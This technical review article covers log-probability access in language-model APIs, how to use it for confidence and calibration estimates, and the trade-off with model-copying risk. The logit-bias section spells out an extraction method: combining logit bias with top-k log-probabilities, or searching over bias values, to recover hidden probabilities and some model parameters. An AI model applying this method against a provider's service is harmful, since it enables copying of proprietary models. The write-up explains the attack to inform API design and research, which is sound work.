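# Log-Probability Access to Language Models: Its Value to Users and Researchers and the Risk of Model Extraction

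## What log-probabilities are and what an API can return

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary size as 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. To write a sentence, the software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

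Most people who build on the strongest models reach them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The company that runs the API always returns the text, and it can choose to return some of the probabilities the model gave to tokens as well. It usually returns these as log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A log-probability of 0 means that the model gave the token a probability of 1, and a more negative number means a less likely token.

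### From scores to log-probabilities

At the end of each pass, the model has reduced the text so far to a list of a few thousand numbers, called its hidden state. It multiplies this list by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score, or logit. Logits can be any size and have no fixed sum. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

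$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to about 171.2. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The natural logarithms of these are the log-probabilities, about -0.14, -2.14 and -4.14.

The log-probabilities are exactly 2 apart, as the logits were. The differences are always the same because $\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the second term is the same for every token (here 5.14). Anyone with the full list of log-probabilities can therefore recover the logits, up to an added constant that doesn't affect the output.

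The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Logarithms turn this product into a sum. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, works through a 14-token reply to a request for a blue heart emoji and its name. Most tokens have log-probabilities very close to 0. The lowest is -0.113, for the colon with its line break. The fourteen log-probabilities add up to about -0.326, and raising *e* to that sum gives the model's probability for this exact reply, 72.19%.

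Because the token probabilities are multiplied together, a long text can have a low probability even when every token in it is likely. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.99 each have a joint probability of 0.37. To compare texts of different lengths, people use perplexity, which they calculate by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities, flipping the sign and exponentiating. Perplexity is 1 when every token has probability 1, and it grows as the tokens become less predictable. For the emoji reply it is about 1.02.

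Tokens are not words, so a word's probability can be spread over several entries. In the same guide, a model sorts a headline about a smartphone into a category, and the two most likely tokens both print as "Technology", presumably because they differ in a leading space or another invisible detail. Readers can also mistake a token's probability for the chance that the text is true. When OpenAI asked a model whether an article on Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer a question that the article only partly covered, the model answered "True" with 99.59% probability.

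### Levels of access

APIs differ in how much of this they expose. The table runs roughly from the shallowest access to the deepest.

| Level of access | What the user receives | A task that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The generated text | Asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree |
| Chosen token's log-probability | One number for each generated token | Computing an answer's perplexity and sending the least certain answers to a person |
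| Top-k log-probabilities | The k most likely tokens at each position, with their numbers | Measuring the gap between the first and second label in a classification |
| Prompt log-probabilities | Numbers for text that the user supplies | Scoring two versions of a sentence to see which the model rates likelier |
| Full vector | A number for every token in the vocabulary | Reading off the probability of a very rare token |
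| Weights | The model's parameters | Retraining the model or studying its internal states, besides everything above |

Some of these levels are independent of each other. An API can offer top-k log-probabilities, which cover text the model writes, without prompt log-probabilities, which cover text it reads, and vice versa. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, describes log-probabilities for output tokens, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. If the chosen token is not among the 20 most likely, the API returns -9999.0 instead of the token's real log-probability. A program that sums log-probabilities without checking for this value will calculate a probability of effectively zero for a sentence that contains even one such token.

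People who run a model on their own machines face no such limits. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has settings for top-k and prompt log-probabilities, and setting either to -1 returns log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes similar options for returning the raw logits of the prompt and the generated text.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, returning the full vectors for a 500-token answer means sending 50 million numbers. Prompt log-probabilities require extra computation in vLLM, which does not store them. Servers normally reuse saved results for prompt openings they have seen before, but vLLM must process the whole prompt again when a request asks for prompt log-probabilities. Providers therefore have some reason to limit access to log-probabilities apart from preventing copying.

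### Logit bias, temperature and rounding

Some APIs also let the user reach into the computation. Logit bias is a setting that adds a chosen amount to the logits of chosen tokens before the software picks one. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) describes returned probabilities as read access to the model's distribution and logit bias as write access. On OpenAI's API the bias runs from -100, which in practice bans a token, to 100, which in practice forces it. OpenAI gives the example of a prompt that reads "Once upon a", where a bias of -100 on the token " time" makes the model continue some other way. (The token without the leading space has a different number and needs a ban of its own.)

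In the toy example, adding a bias of 2 to the second token changes the logits to 5, 5 and 1, which gives the first two tokens a probability of about 0.495 each. Banning the first token instead gives the second and third tokens probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

An API that both returns log-probabilities and accepts logit biases reveals more than an API that does only one of these. Suppose it returns only the top two log-probabilities, which leaves out the third token's value of -4.14. A user adds a bias of 4 to that token, raising its logit from 1 to 5, and it appears in the list with the same log-probability as the first token. Without the bias, the third token must therefore be 4 below the first, whose unbiased log-probability was -0.14, so its exact value is -4.14. Repeating this for other tokens recovers the full vector from a top-k API, and Carlini and colleagues used this method to extract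 some of the parameters of commercial models.

Logit bias can reveal information about a model's probabilities even when an API doesn't return any. If the software always picks the most likely token, a user can raise the bias on another token until the software picks that one instead. The bias at which this happens equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. A binary search between 0 and 100 finds this gap to within 0.01 in only fourteen queries. Calculating the other token's probability from the gap also requires the top token's probability.

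The software divides every logit by a setting called temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy probabilities become 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003; at 2, they become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At 0, the software takes the top token.

An API can report log-probabilities from before or after this step. By default, vLLM reports them from before temperature and penalties are applied, so they differ from the probabilities used to choose each token, but a setting changes this. A user with text-only access sees only samples from the adjusted distribution. At a temperature of 0, these samples reveal almost nothing about the probabilities, since the same answer should come back every time.

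The log-probabilities are also less precise than their eight decimal places suggest. In the outputs that OpenAI publishes for autocompletion, the values for alternative tokens at the same position always differ by a multiple of one eighth, such as 0.25, 3.5, 4.125 or 7.625. Storing logits of moderate size in a common 16-bit number format would produce this pattern, though OpenAI does not explain it. A step of one eighth changes the probability by a factor of 1.13, so the tie between "is" and "My" at 49.25% in one of the examples may well be an artefact of this rounding.

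The software used to run a model also adds noise to its log-probabilities. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a thread on a developers' forum, a user ran the same model in two programs and got log-probabilities with a relative error of just under 1%. This hardly matters for sorting news headlines, but it does when looking for small differences between two services.

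### When the model reasons before it answers

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and the API often hides it. This changes what the answer's log-probability refers to. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the relation, with *x* for the question, *z* for a reasoning trace and *y* for the answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

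The quantity on the left is the probability that the model gives this answer to this question. A single call returns only the last factor on the right, the probability of the answer given the one trace that the model happened to write. These can be very different. If half of all traces conclude "A" and half conclude "B", and the model gives the matching answer a probability of 0.99 after each trace, then the overall probability of each answer is about 0.5, but a call that gives the answer its trace reached returns 0.99.

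Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found something close to this in *The Cost of Reasoning*, which tested open-weight models that take both images and text, with and without reasoning, on four sets of visual questions. One model misread a 2-inch length as 3 inches, and the probability it assigned to the wrong answer rose as its reasoning trace approached that answer. Across the tests, reasoning usually made the models more accurate, but it made the answer's token probabilities worse for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers still distinguished them about as well as it did without reasoning, and often better. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, but the formula does not depend on model size or on images.

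A user could in principle correct the number by averaging the answer's probability over many traces. But if each trace almost completely determines the answer, every probability in the average is close to 0 or 1, and the user learns little more than by counting answers. Log-probabilities then lose much of their advantage over plain text, at least for the final answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, requesting log-probabilities from that recent model raises an error unless the user turns reasoning off.

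### What it costs to do without

If an API returns no log-probabilities, a user can estimate a token's probability by sending the same text repeatedly and dividing the number of times the token comes next by the number of samples. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives this as the fallback for closed models.

The price follows from elementary statistics. Each sample is a coin toss that comes up with probability *p*, so after *n* independent samples the standard error of the estimate is

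$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Estimating a token's probability *p* with a standard error of *s* takes $n = p(1-p)/s^2$ samples. If the probability is 0.9 and the standard error is 0.01, that is 0.09 divided by 0.0001, or 900 samples. To be 95% sure that the estimate is within 0.01 of the true probability, the user needs nearly four times as many.

Rare tokens require far more samples. An absolute error of 0.01 is too large to be useful for them, so the target error should be a fraction of *p* itself. With a relative error *r*, the formula becomes $n = (1-p)/(p\,r^2)$, so the number of samples needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the token's probability. At *p* = 0.001 and a relative error of 10%, about 100,000 samples are needed. The 900 samples that sufficed for the common token would miss this one about 41% of the time, and the estimated log-probability would then be minus infinity.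 Even 100,000 samples estimate the log-probability of only one token at one position, while a single pass of the model computes it for every token in a supplied text.

OpenAI lets one call return up to 128 replies and charges for the tokens in all of them, so 900 samples take eight calls and 100,000 take 782. With one-token replies, this is affordable occasionally, but hardly for every token of every document. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) rejected repeated sampling as too costly and used a single sample. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), whose test items depend on surprisal (the log-probability with its sign flipped), also notes that sampling loses the efficiency of a single pass.

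Some tasks don't need exact log-probabilities. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) requires only a rough ranking of which continuations are likelier, and found that counts from at most 16 samples per text opening gave much the same ranking as the true log-probabilities. But the experiment covered three million openings, so even this method could take up to 48 million samples.

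A log-probability that saves a researcher 900 samples saves just as many for someone trying to copy the model. A list of 20 alternatives at each position also gives the copy more to learn from in training than the single token the original model picked. Providers still advertise the feature. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) recommends it to Google's customers for flagging doubtful classifications and for checking whether an answer is based on the documents supplied.

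In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer asks for the log-probabilities of only a few labels, such as "Art" and "Sports". Another user replies that OpenAI is probably trying to prevent that so nobody can steal its models. Both have a point, since OpenAI cannot identify who is asking from the numbers alone. The dispute is over how much a copier gains from log-probabilities beyond what the text already provides, and how much everyone else loses by having to use the best substitute.

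## Estimating confidence from token probabilities

A company that answers customers' questions with a language model can't check every answer by hand, so it needs a score for choosing which ones to check. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) describes token-level confidence scores as the most commonly deployed signal of this kind. A developer on OpenAI's user forum reports using log-probabilities to rate answers based on retrieved documents, and having to stop when moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini (*Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*).

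A confidence score can rank answers, so that wrong ones tend to score lower than right ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score can also be calibrated, so that answers scored at 80%, for example, are right 80% of the time. Halving every calibrated score would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the scores too low. A company that sends the lowest-scoring tenth of its answers for human review needs only the ranking, but one that skips review for answers scored above 95% also needs calibration.

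### Scores from a single answer

The simplest score is the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer *s* with *N* tokens to a question *x*, it is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities:

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Anyone who receives the chosen tokens' log-probabilities can add them up to get the log-probability of the whole answer, without calling the model again. But this sum tends to be lower for longer answers. The common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the sum by the number of tokens, as in perplexity. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but say that it has some empirical success and little theoretical justification.

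Summing token log-probabilities can rank answers differently from length normalisation, which averages them. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.6, and another has twelve tokens with probability 0.95 each. The second answer has a joint probability of 0.54, so it ranks slightly below the first when the log-probabilities are summed. Length normalisation gives scores of 0.6 and 0.95, so the second answer ranks far above the first. If the longer answer restates the question before giving a doubtful name, the restated words are easy to predict and raise the average, which obscures the name's low probability.

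*Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses the lowest token probability in the answer. If a model writes a year as four digits with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.55, the length-normalised score is 0.85 and the minimum is 0.55. The minimum is the better estimate here, because the year is only about as reliable as its last digit. The paper claims that a product of probabilities can also mask a single doubtful token. This seems wrong, because such a product is never larger than its smallest factor (here it is 0.53). The problem with the product is that many slightly doubtful tokens can lower it as much as one very doubtful token.

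These scores look only at the tokens the software picked. Token entropy looks at the alternatives as well:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v) \ln p_i(v)$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. It is 0.44 for three tokens with probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and 1.10 for three equally likely tokens.

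Calculating the exact entropy requires the full probability vector, but the top 20 tokens often give a close estimate. If those 20 tokens have 99% of the probability and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the missing 1% adds between 0.05 and 0.16 nats to the entropy, depending on how evenly it is spread across the other tokens.

High entropy can have causes other than doubt about the facts. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" were common among the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each reasoning trace. The paper interprets these as points where the model chooses between lines of reasoning. Several words might work equally well at such a point, which presumably accounts for some of the entropy.

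Every score so far has the same problem, because the probability of a text depends on its wording as well as the claim it makes. If a model could answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", it divides its probability among them, and each one gets a low score even if the model never names another city.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

One way to remove the effect of wording is to turn the question into a choice between two labels. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first have the model answer a question. They then show it the question and its proposed answer, ask whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and take the probability of "A", which they call P(True). This method needs one more short call and the log-probability of one label at a single position, which top-k access will usually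 include.

Researchers at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and code. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Adding twenty worked examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less with code and word problems than with short answers. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

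Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, isolated a related effect in six open-weight chat models. They put the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message, then asked for P(True). On average, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, whether or not the answer was right. A developer who uses P(True) can therefore get a better confidence estimate by pasting the answer into the user's message.

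### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues keep the free-form answers and group them by meaning. One of their examples is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, but a model given the same prompt twice may say G12C the first time and G12D the second. They call such arbitrary wrong answers confabulations and designed semantic entropy to detect them.

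The method samples several answers to the same question and records the probability of each. A second language model then checks pairs of answers for entailment, which means that if one is true, the other must be true as well. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. The method adds up the probabilities in each group, divides by the total for all samples, and computes the entropy over the groups:

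$$P(C_k) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} P(s \mid x)}, \qquad SE = -\sum_k P(C_k) \ln P(C_k)$$

Suppose five samples give these answers, with invented probabilities:

| Sampled answer | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 0.30 | G12C |
| It targets KRAS G12C | 0.15 | G12C |
| Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C | 0.05 | G12C |
| KRAS G12D | 0.20 | G12D |
| It targets KRAS G12D | 0.05 | G12D |

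The first group totals 0.50 and the second 0.25. Dividing each by their sum, 0.75, gives 0.667 and 0.333, so the semantic entropy is 0.667 × 0.405 + 0.333 × 1.099, or about 0.64. This is close to 0.69, the maximum for two groups, so the score correctly shows that the model is split between them.

Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.40. If all five answers had named G12C with the same probabilities, this naive entropy would still be 1.40, while the semantic entropy would be 0. (Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities in place of the plain ones above. These can add up to more than 1, so the division is essential.)

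The probabilities add little in this example. Counting the answers, three in one group and two in the other, gives an entropy of 0.67, compared with 0.64 using the probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version and found that it performed about as well as the full one. They developed it because GPT-4 did not return log-probabilities at the time.

The method can also group answers incorrectly. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

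Another weakness is that the division discards the samples' total probability. If every sample falls into one group, the semantic entropy is 0 whether the samples' probabilities add up to 0.75 or 0.0075. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that semantic entropy fails in some cases because of the limits of entropy itself, and proposes an alternative. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that small perturbations of a model can greatly change its sequence probabilities and therefore the semantic entropy.

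### How post-training affects calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into *M* bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers and |*B*ₘ| the number in bin *m*. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Sixty answers have an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them are right, so the gap is 0.15. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.65, and 24 are right, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

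A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful score. A model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0, but its score can't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Müller and colleagues warn about this and plot the full distribution of scores alongside the ECE. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use bins of equal width, so their ECE figures aren't strictly comparable.

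Developers build a chat model by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions and respond in ways that people prefer, which is called post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and post-trained models on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, taking the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it.

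GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer ones show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and chat versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, reading the probability of each letter directly:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
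| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate but less well calibrated, and in each family the smaller model's calibration worsened more. The researchers also ran the post-trained models without the chat format and found that post-training caused most of the loss of calibration, raising the ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points. The chat format added another 2.7 points. P(True) also became less well calibrated. Its ECE rose from 0.03 in the base version to 0.11 in the chat version for the larger Llama, and from 0.02 to 0.65 for the smaller Gemma.

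*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation. Pre-training and fine-tuning on example responses both reward a model for giving each token the probability with which it actually occurs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another, does not. The paper compared three versions of one Mistral model: the base model, one fine-tuned on examples, and one that had also gone through DPO. Only the DPO version was badly calibrated. Benchmark scoring may make this worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

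Studies disagree about how post-training affects calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models and found a lower ECE and a higher AUROC after post-training, at every model size and with all three of its methods. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for the same family. The prompt could be part of the reason, because a base model that doesn't understand the format of a question can look badly calibrated. To address this, Müller and colleagues wrote four prompts and checked how much probability each model put on the permitted letters. They still found that post-training worsened calibration in most families, though not in Mistral's.

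Users who have the log-probabilities can partly correct a model's poor calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that, on three different tests, a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained with human feedback. Applying this temperature means dividing each option's log-probability by 2.5 and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1, which changes probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.83 and 0.17. A user needs some questions with known answers to find the right temperature.

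*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calibrates confidence without known answers by using a small base model as a guide. Using Gemma 3 12B, the method reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. On medical exam questions, it reduced a DPO-trained Llama model's ECE from 25.2% to 5.4%.

Temperature scaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model is equally confident in both. Müller and colleagues found that many post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter for almost every question. If the right and wrong answers all have a confidence of 0.9999, raising the temperature lowers every confidence to the same number.

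### After a chain of reasoning

Welch and colleagues found that, in models that take images, a reasoning trace can raise the probability of the answer it leads to, even when that answer is wrong. But this doesn't happen in every model. Müller and colleagues tested reasoning models from several developers on multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of the final letter. The traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral converged on one option early, and the final probabilities were close to certainty. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 produced much longer traces that compared several options, and their probabilities remained spread out, with calibration about as good as the base models' or better. The researchers suspect that the training methods explain the difference, but they had no access to the training details.

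Qwen3 stayed calibrated here, where it reasoned before answering, but lost calibration in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, where it had to answer immediately. A similar difference might also explain Qwen3's favourable result in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that a model's answers are well calibrated over their meanings when the model can work out the distribution of possible answers before it starts writing. The model can't do this for questions that take many steps, so reasoning may harm calibration in general, and the paper found that it can do so even in base models. On multi-step science questions, however, Müller and colleagues found that the share of sampled answers that agreed was still a well-calibrated confidence score.

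A user who can see the trace could look for uncertainty earlier in it. *TERMINATOR* (2026) averages the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position and flips the sign. The result is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 then have very negative log-probabilities. Averaged over many traces, this measure spikes where the final answer first appears, but the spike doesn't indicate whether that answer is correct.

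### Which scores find wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues compared their method with three others on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. They used six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and averaged the AUROC over all thirty combinations:

| Score | What it needs besides the text | Average AUROC |
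|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Log-probabilities of ten sampled answers | 0.790 |
| P(True), with examples and sampled answers | Log-probability of one label | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Log-probabilities of ten sampled answers | 0.691 |
| Regression on the hidden state | The model's internal state and a set of graded answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy and naive entropy use the same log-probabilities, so the difference of 0.1 comes entirely from grouping by meaning. The regression had the deepest access but performed worst. It did well on the kind of questions it was trained on and worse on others. These models are several generations old, and P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller today.

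An AUROC of 0.79 means that a wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a right one about four times in five. Some misses are unavoidable. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, the answer has a high probability and a semantic entropy of 0, and the model may well rate it as true.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem, because probabilities rescaled over the listed options add up to 1 even if all the options are wrong. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" and found that even their largest model chose it too rarely.

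More recent comparisons also favour scores based on meaning. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) tested models that take audio as well as text, and found that semantic entropy, its discrete version and P(True) generally beat token-level entropy, with or without length normalisation. The ranking still depended on the model. On the AQUA benchmark, P(True) was best for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, while length-normalised entropy was best for the 3-billion-parameter version.

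*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia (TriviaQA), mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval), using Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two best methods overall measure how similar the sampled answers are to each other and need no log-probabilities. How well a method worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first.

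Müller and colleagues ran the hardest test for token probabilities, with average answer lengths ranging from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on expert science questions. One of their four methods was designed to keep synonyms from counting as doubt, without repeated sampling. For each token, it takes the most likely alternatives and uses a second model to separate those that keep the meaning from those that contradict it. It then multiplies the resulting confidences together, which gives a fragile score over so many tokens. The method failed systematically, as did asking the models to state their confidence in words. Only agreement among sampled answers was well calibrated.

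Log-probabilities therefore add little for someone who has the budget to sample ten answers and compare them, but they matter more when there is only one answer. For a 500-token answer, ten samples mean generating 5,000 tokens, plus the calls that compare them. P(True) requires the model to read the answer back and generate a single label, while the sequence score requires no additional model calls. A company that handles millions of requests could use the sequence score on all of them and sample again only where it is low, although this would miss wrong answers to which the model gave a high probability.

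## Estimating confidence when probabilities are withheld

When an API returns only text, the simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask for one in the prompt, which is called verbal confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models for their best guess at an answer and the probability that it was correct. In one variant, the model gives four guesses with a probability for each, and the user keeps the one with the highest probability. In another, the model picks a phrase such as "Almost certain", which the researchers converted to a number using a survey of 123 people.

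Tian and colleagues sometimes describe their baseline as log probabilities, but most of the models didn't return any, so they sampled ten answers and took the share that matched the most common one. Their main result therefore compares two text-only methods. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 with sampling and 0.024 with verbal confidence. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, it was 0.219 with sampling, 0.201 with verbal confidence and 0.056 when the model was asked for four guesses. The errors were higher on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, at 0.445, 0.350 and 0.198 respectively. For Claude 1 on SciQ, however, verbal confidence had a larger error than sampling, 0.265 against 0.216. The paper describes its measure as an average of squared gaps, so these figures may not be comparable with calibration errors reported elsewhere.

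*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) found that models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, and were right much less often than those levels implied. It also reports an AUROC of 0.522 for text-only methods and 0.605 for methods that use token probabilities. The paper calls this gap narrow, but 0.522 is barely better than guessing, while 0.605 is at least a weak signal.

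Newer models also tend to repeat a few confidence values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify the sentences in SST-2 as positive or negative. It gave only eight distinct confidence values across the whole set, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. With so few values, users have few thresholds to choose from when deciding which answers to reject. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, but the next available threshold rejected 39.7%.

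A model can also contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the verbal confidence of Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.554, and 97.7% of its values were at the ceiling. A classifier trained on the same model's hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.805.

### Agreement between samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. For an answer *Y* and *M* sampled answers, Xiong and colleagues define the confidence as

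$$C = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{Y_i = Y\}$$

If eight of ten samples match the answer, its estimated confidence is 0.8. A program can count the matches without help when the answers are labels or numbers. For free-form answers, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* suggests first having a strong model reduce each one to a single word.

The discrete form of semantic entropy also needs only counts. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning, the entropy is 0.80.

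If a model gives an answer with a different meaning 10% of the time, ten samples have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing it, and three samples have a 73% chance. A low temperature makes a miss more likely. *SENECA* (2026) tries to correct for this by estimating the total probability of meanings that haven't appeared in the samples.

Log-probabilities seem to help more when there are few samples. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) tested a LLaMA model on TriviaQA with three samples per question. Semantic entropy with log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.821 for the best text-only measure and 0.787 for counting the different meanings. P(True), which also needs log-probabilities, scored only 0.565. The model is old, but semantic entropy's advantage is plausible because three samples give only a rough idea of how common each answer is.

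Longer texts need a different method, because a biography can contain twenty correct facts and one invented date. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) samples several more versions of the text and scores each sentence of the original by how consistent it is with them, since a fact the model learned in training should recur and an invented one should vary. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) explains that the consistency score can come from text similarity, from questions that a second model answers using each version, or from counts of word sequences.

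SelfCheckGPT detected false sentences better than the baselines, which included GPT-3's own token probabilities and those of an open-weight model used as a proxy. But the test used only 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. The best variant, which prompts a model to judge consistency, also needs a lot of computation. Checking each of 8 sentences against each of 20 samples takes 160 calls for one passage, plus 20 to generate the samples.

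Measuring agreement among sampled answers misses errors that the model repeats every time. Semantic entropy computed with log-probabilities misses them too, so a user who has only text is no worse at detecting these errors.

### Asking a model to check the answer

A verifier is a model that judges an answer after another call has produced it. Xiong and colleagues tested a text-only version called self-probing, in which the user pastes the question and answer into a new session and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. This requires one more call, but it should avoid some of the overconfidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when an answer appears in the model's own turn.

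A user can also estimate P(True) without log-probabilities by repeatedly asking the model whether an answer is true and counting how often it says yes. With GPT-3.5, Tian and colleagues found that this method gave calibration errors of 0.164 on TriviaQA, 0.312 on SciQ and 0.470 on TruthfulQA. Asking once for a percentage took fewer calls and gave lower errors of 0.068, 0.234 and 0.389.

Verifiers can be poorly calibrated even with log-probabilities. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) read the probability of "True" directly from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on science questions. The calibration error was 0.320, against 0.383 for the answer's length-normalised likelihood. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had models rate supplied answers. They found that verbal confidence barely separated a correct answer from a plausible wrong one and changed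 with how a correct answer was written.

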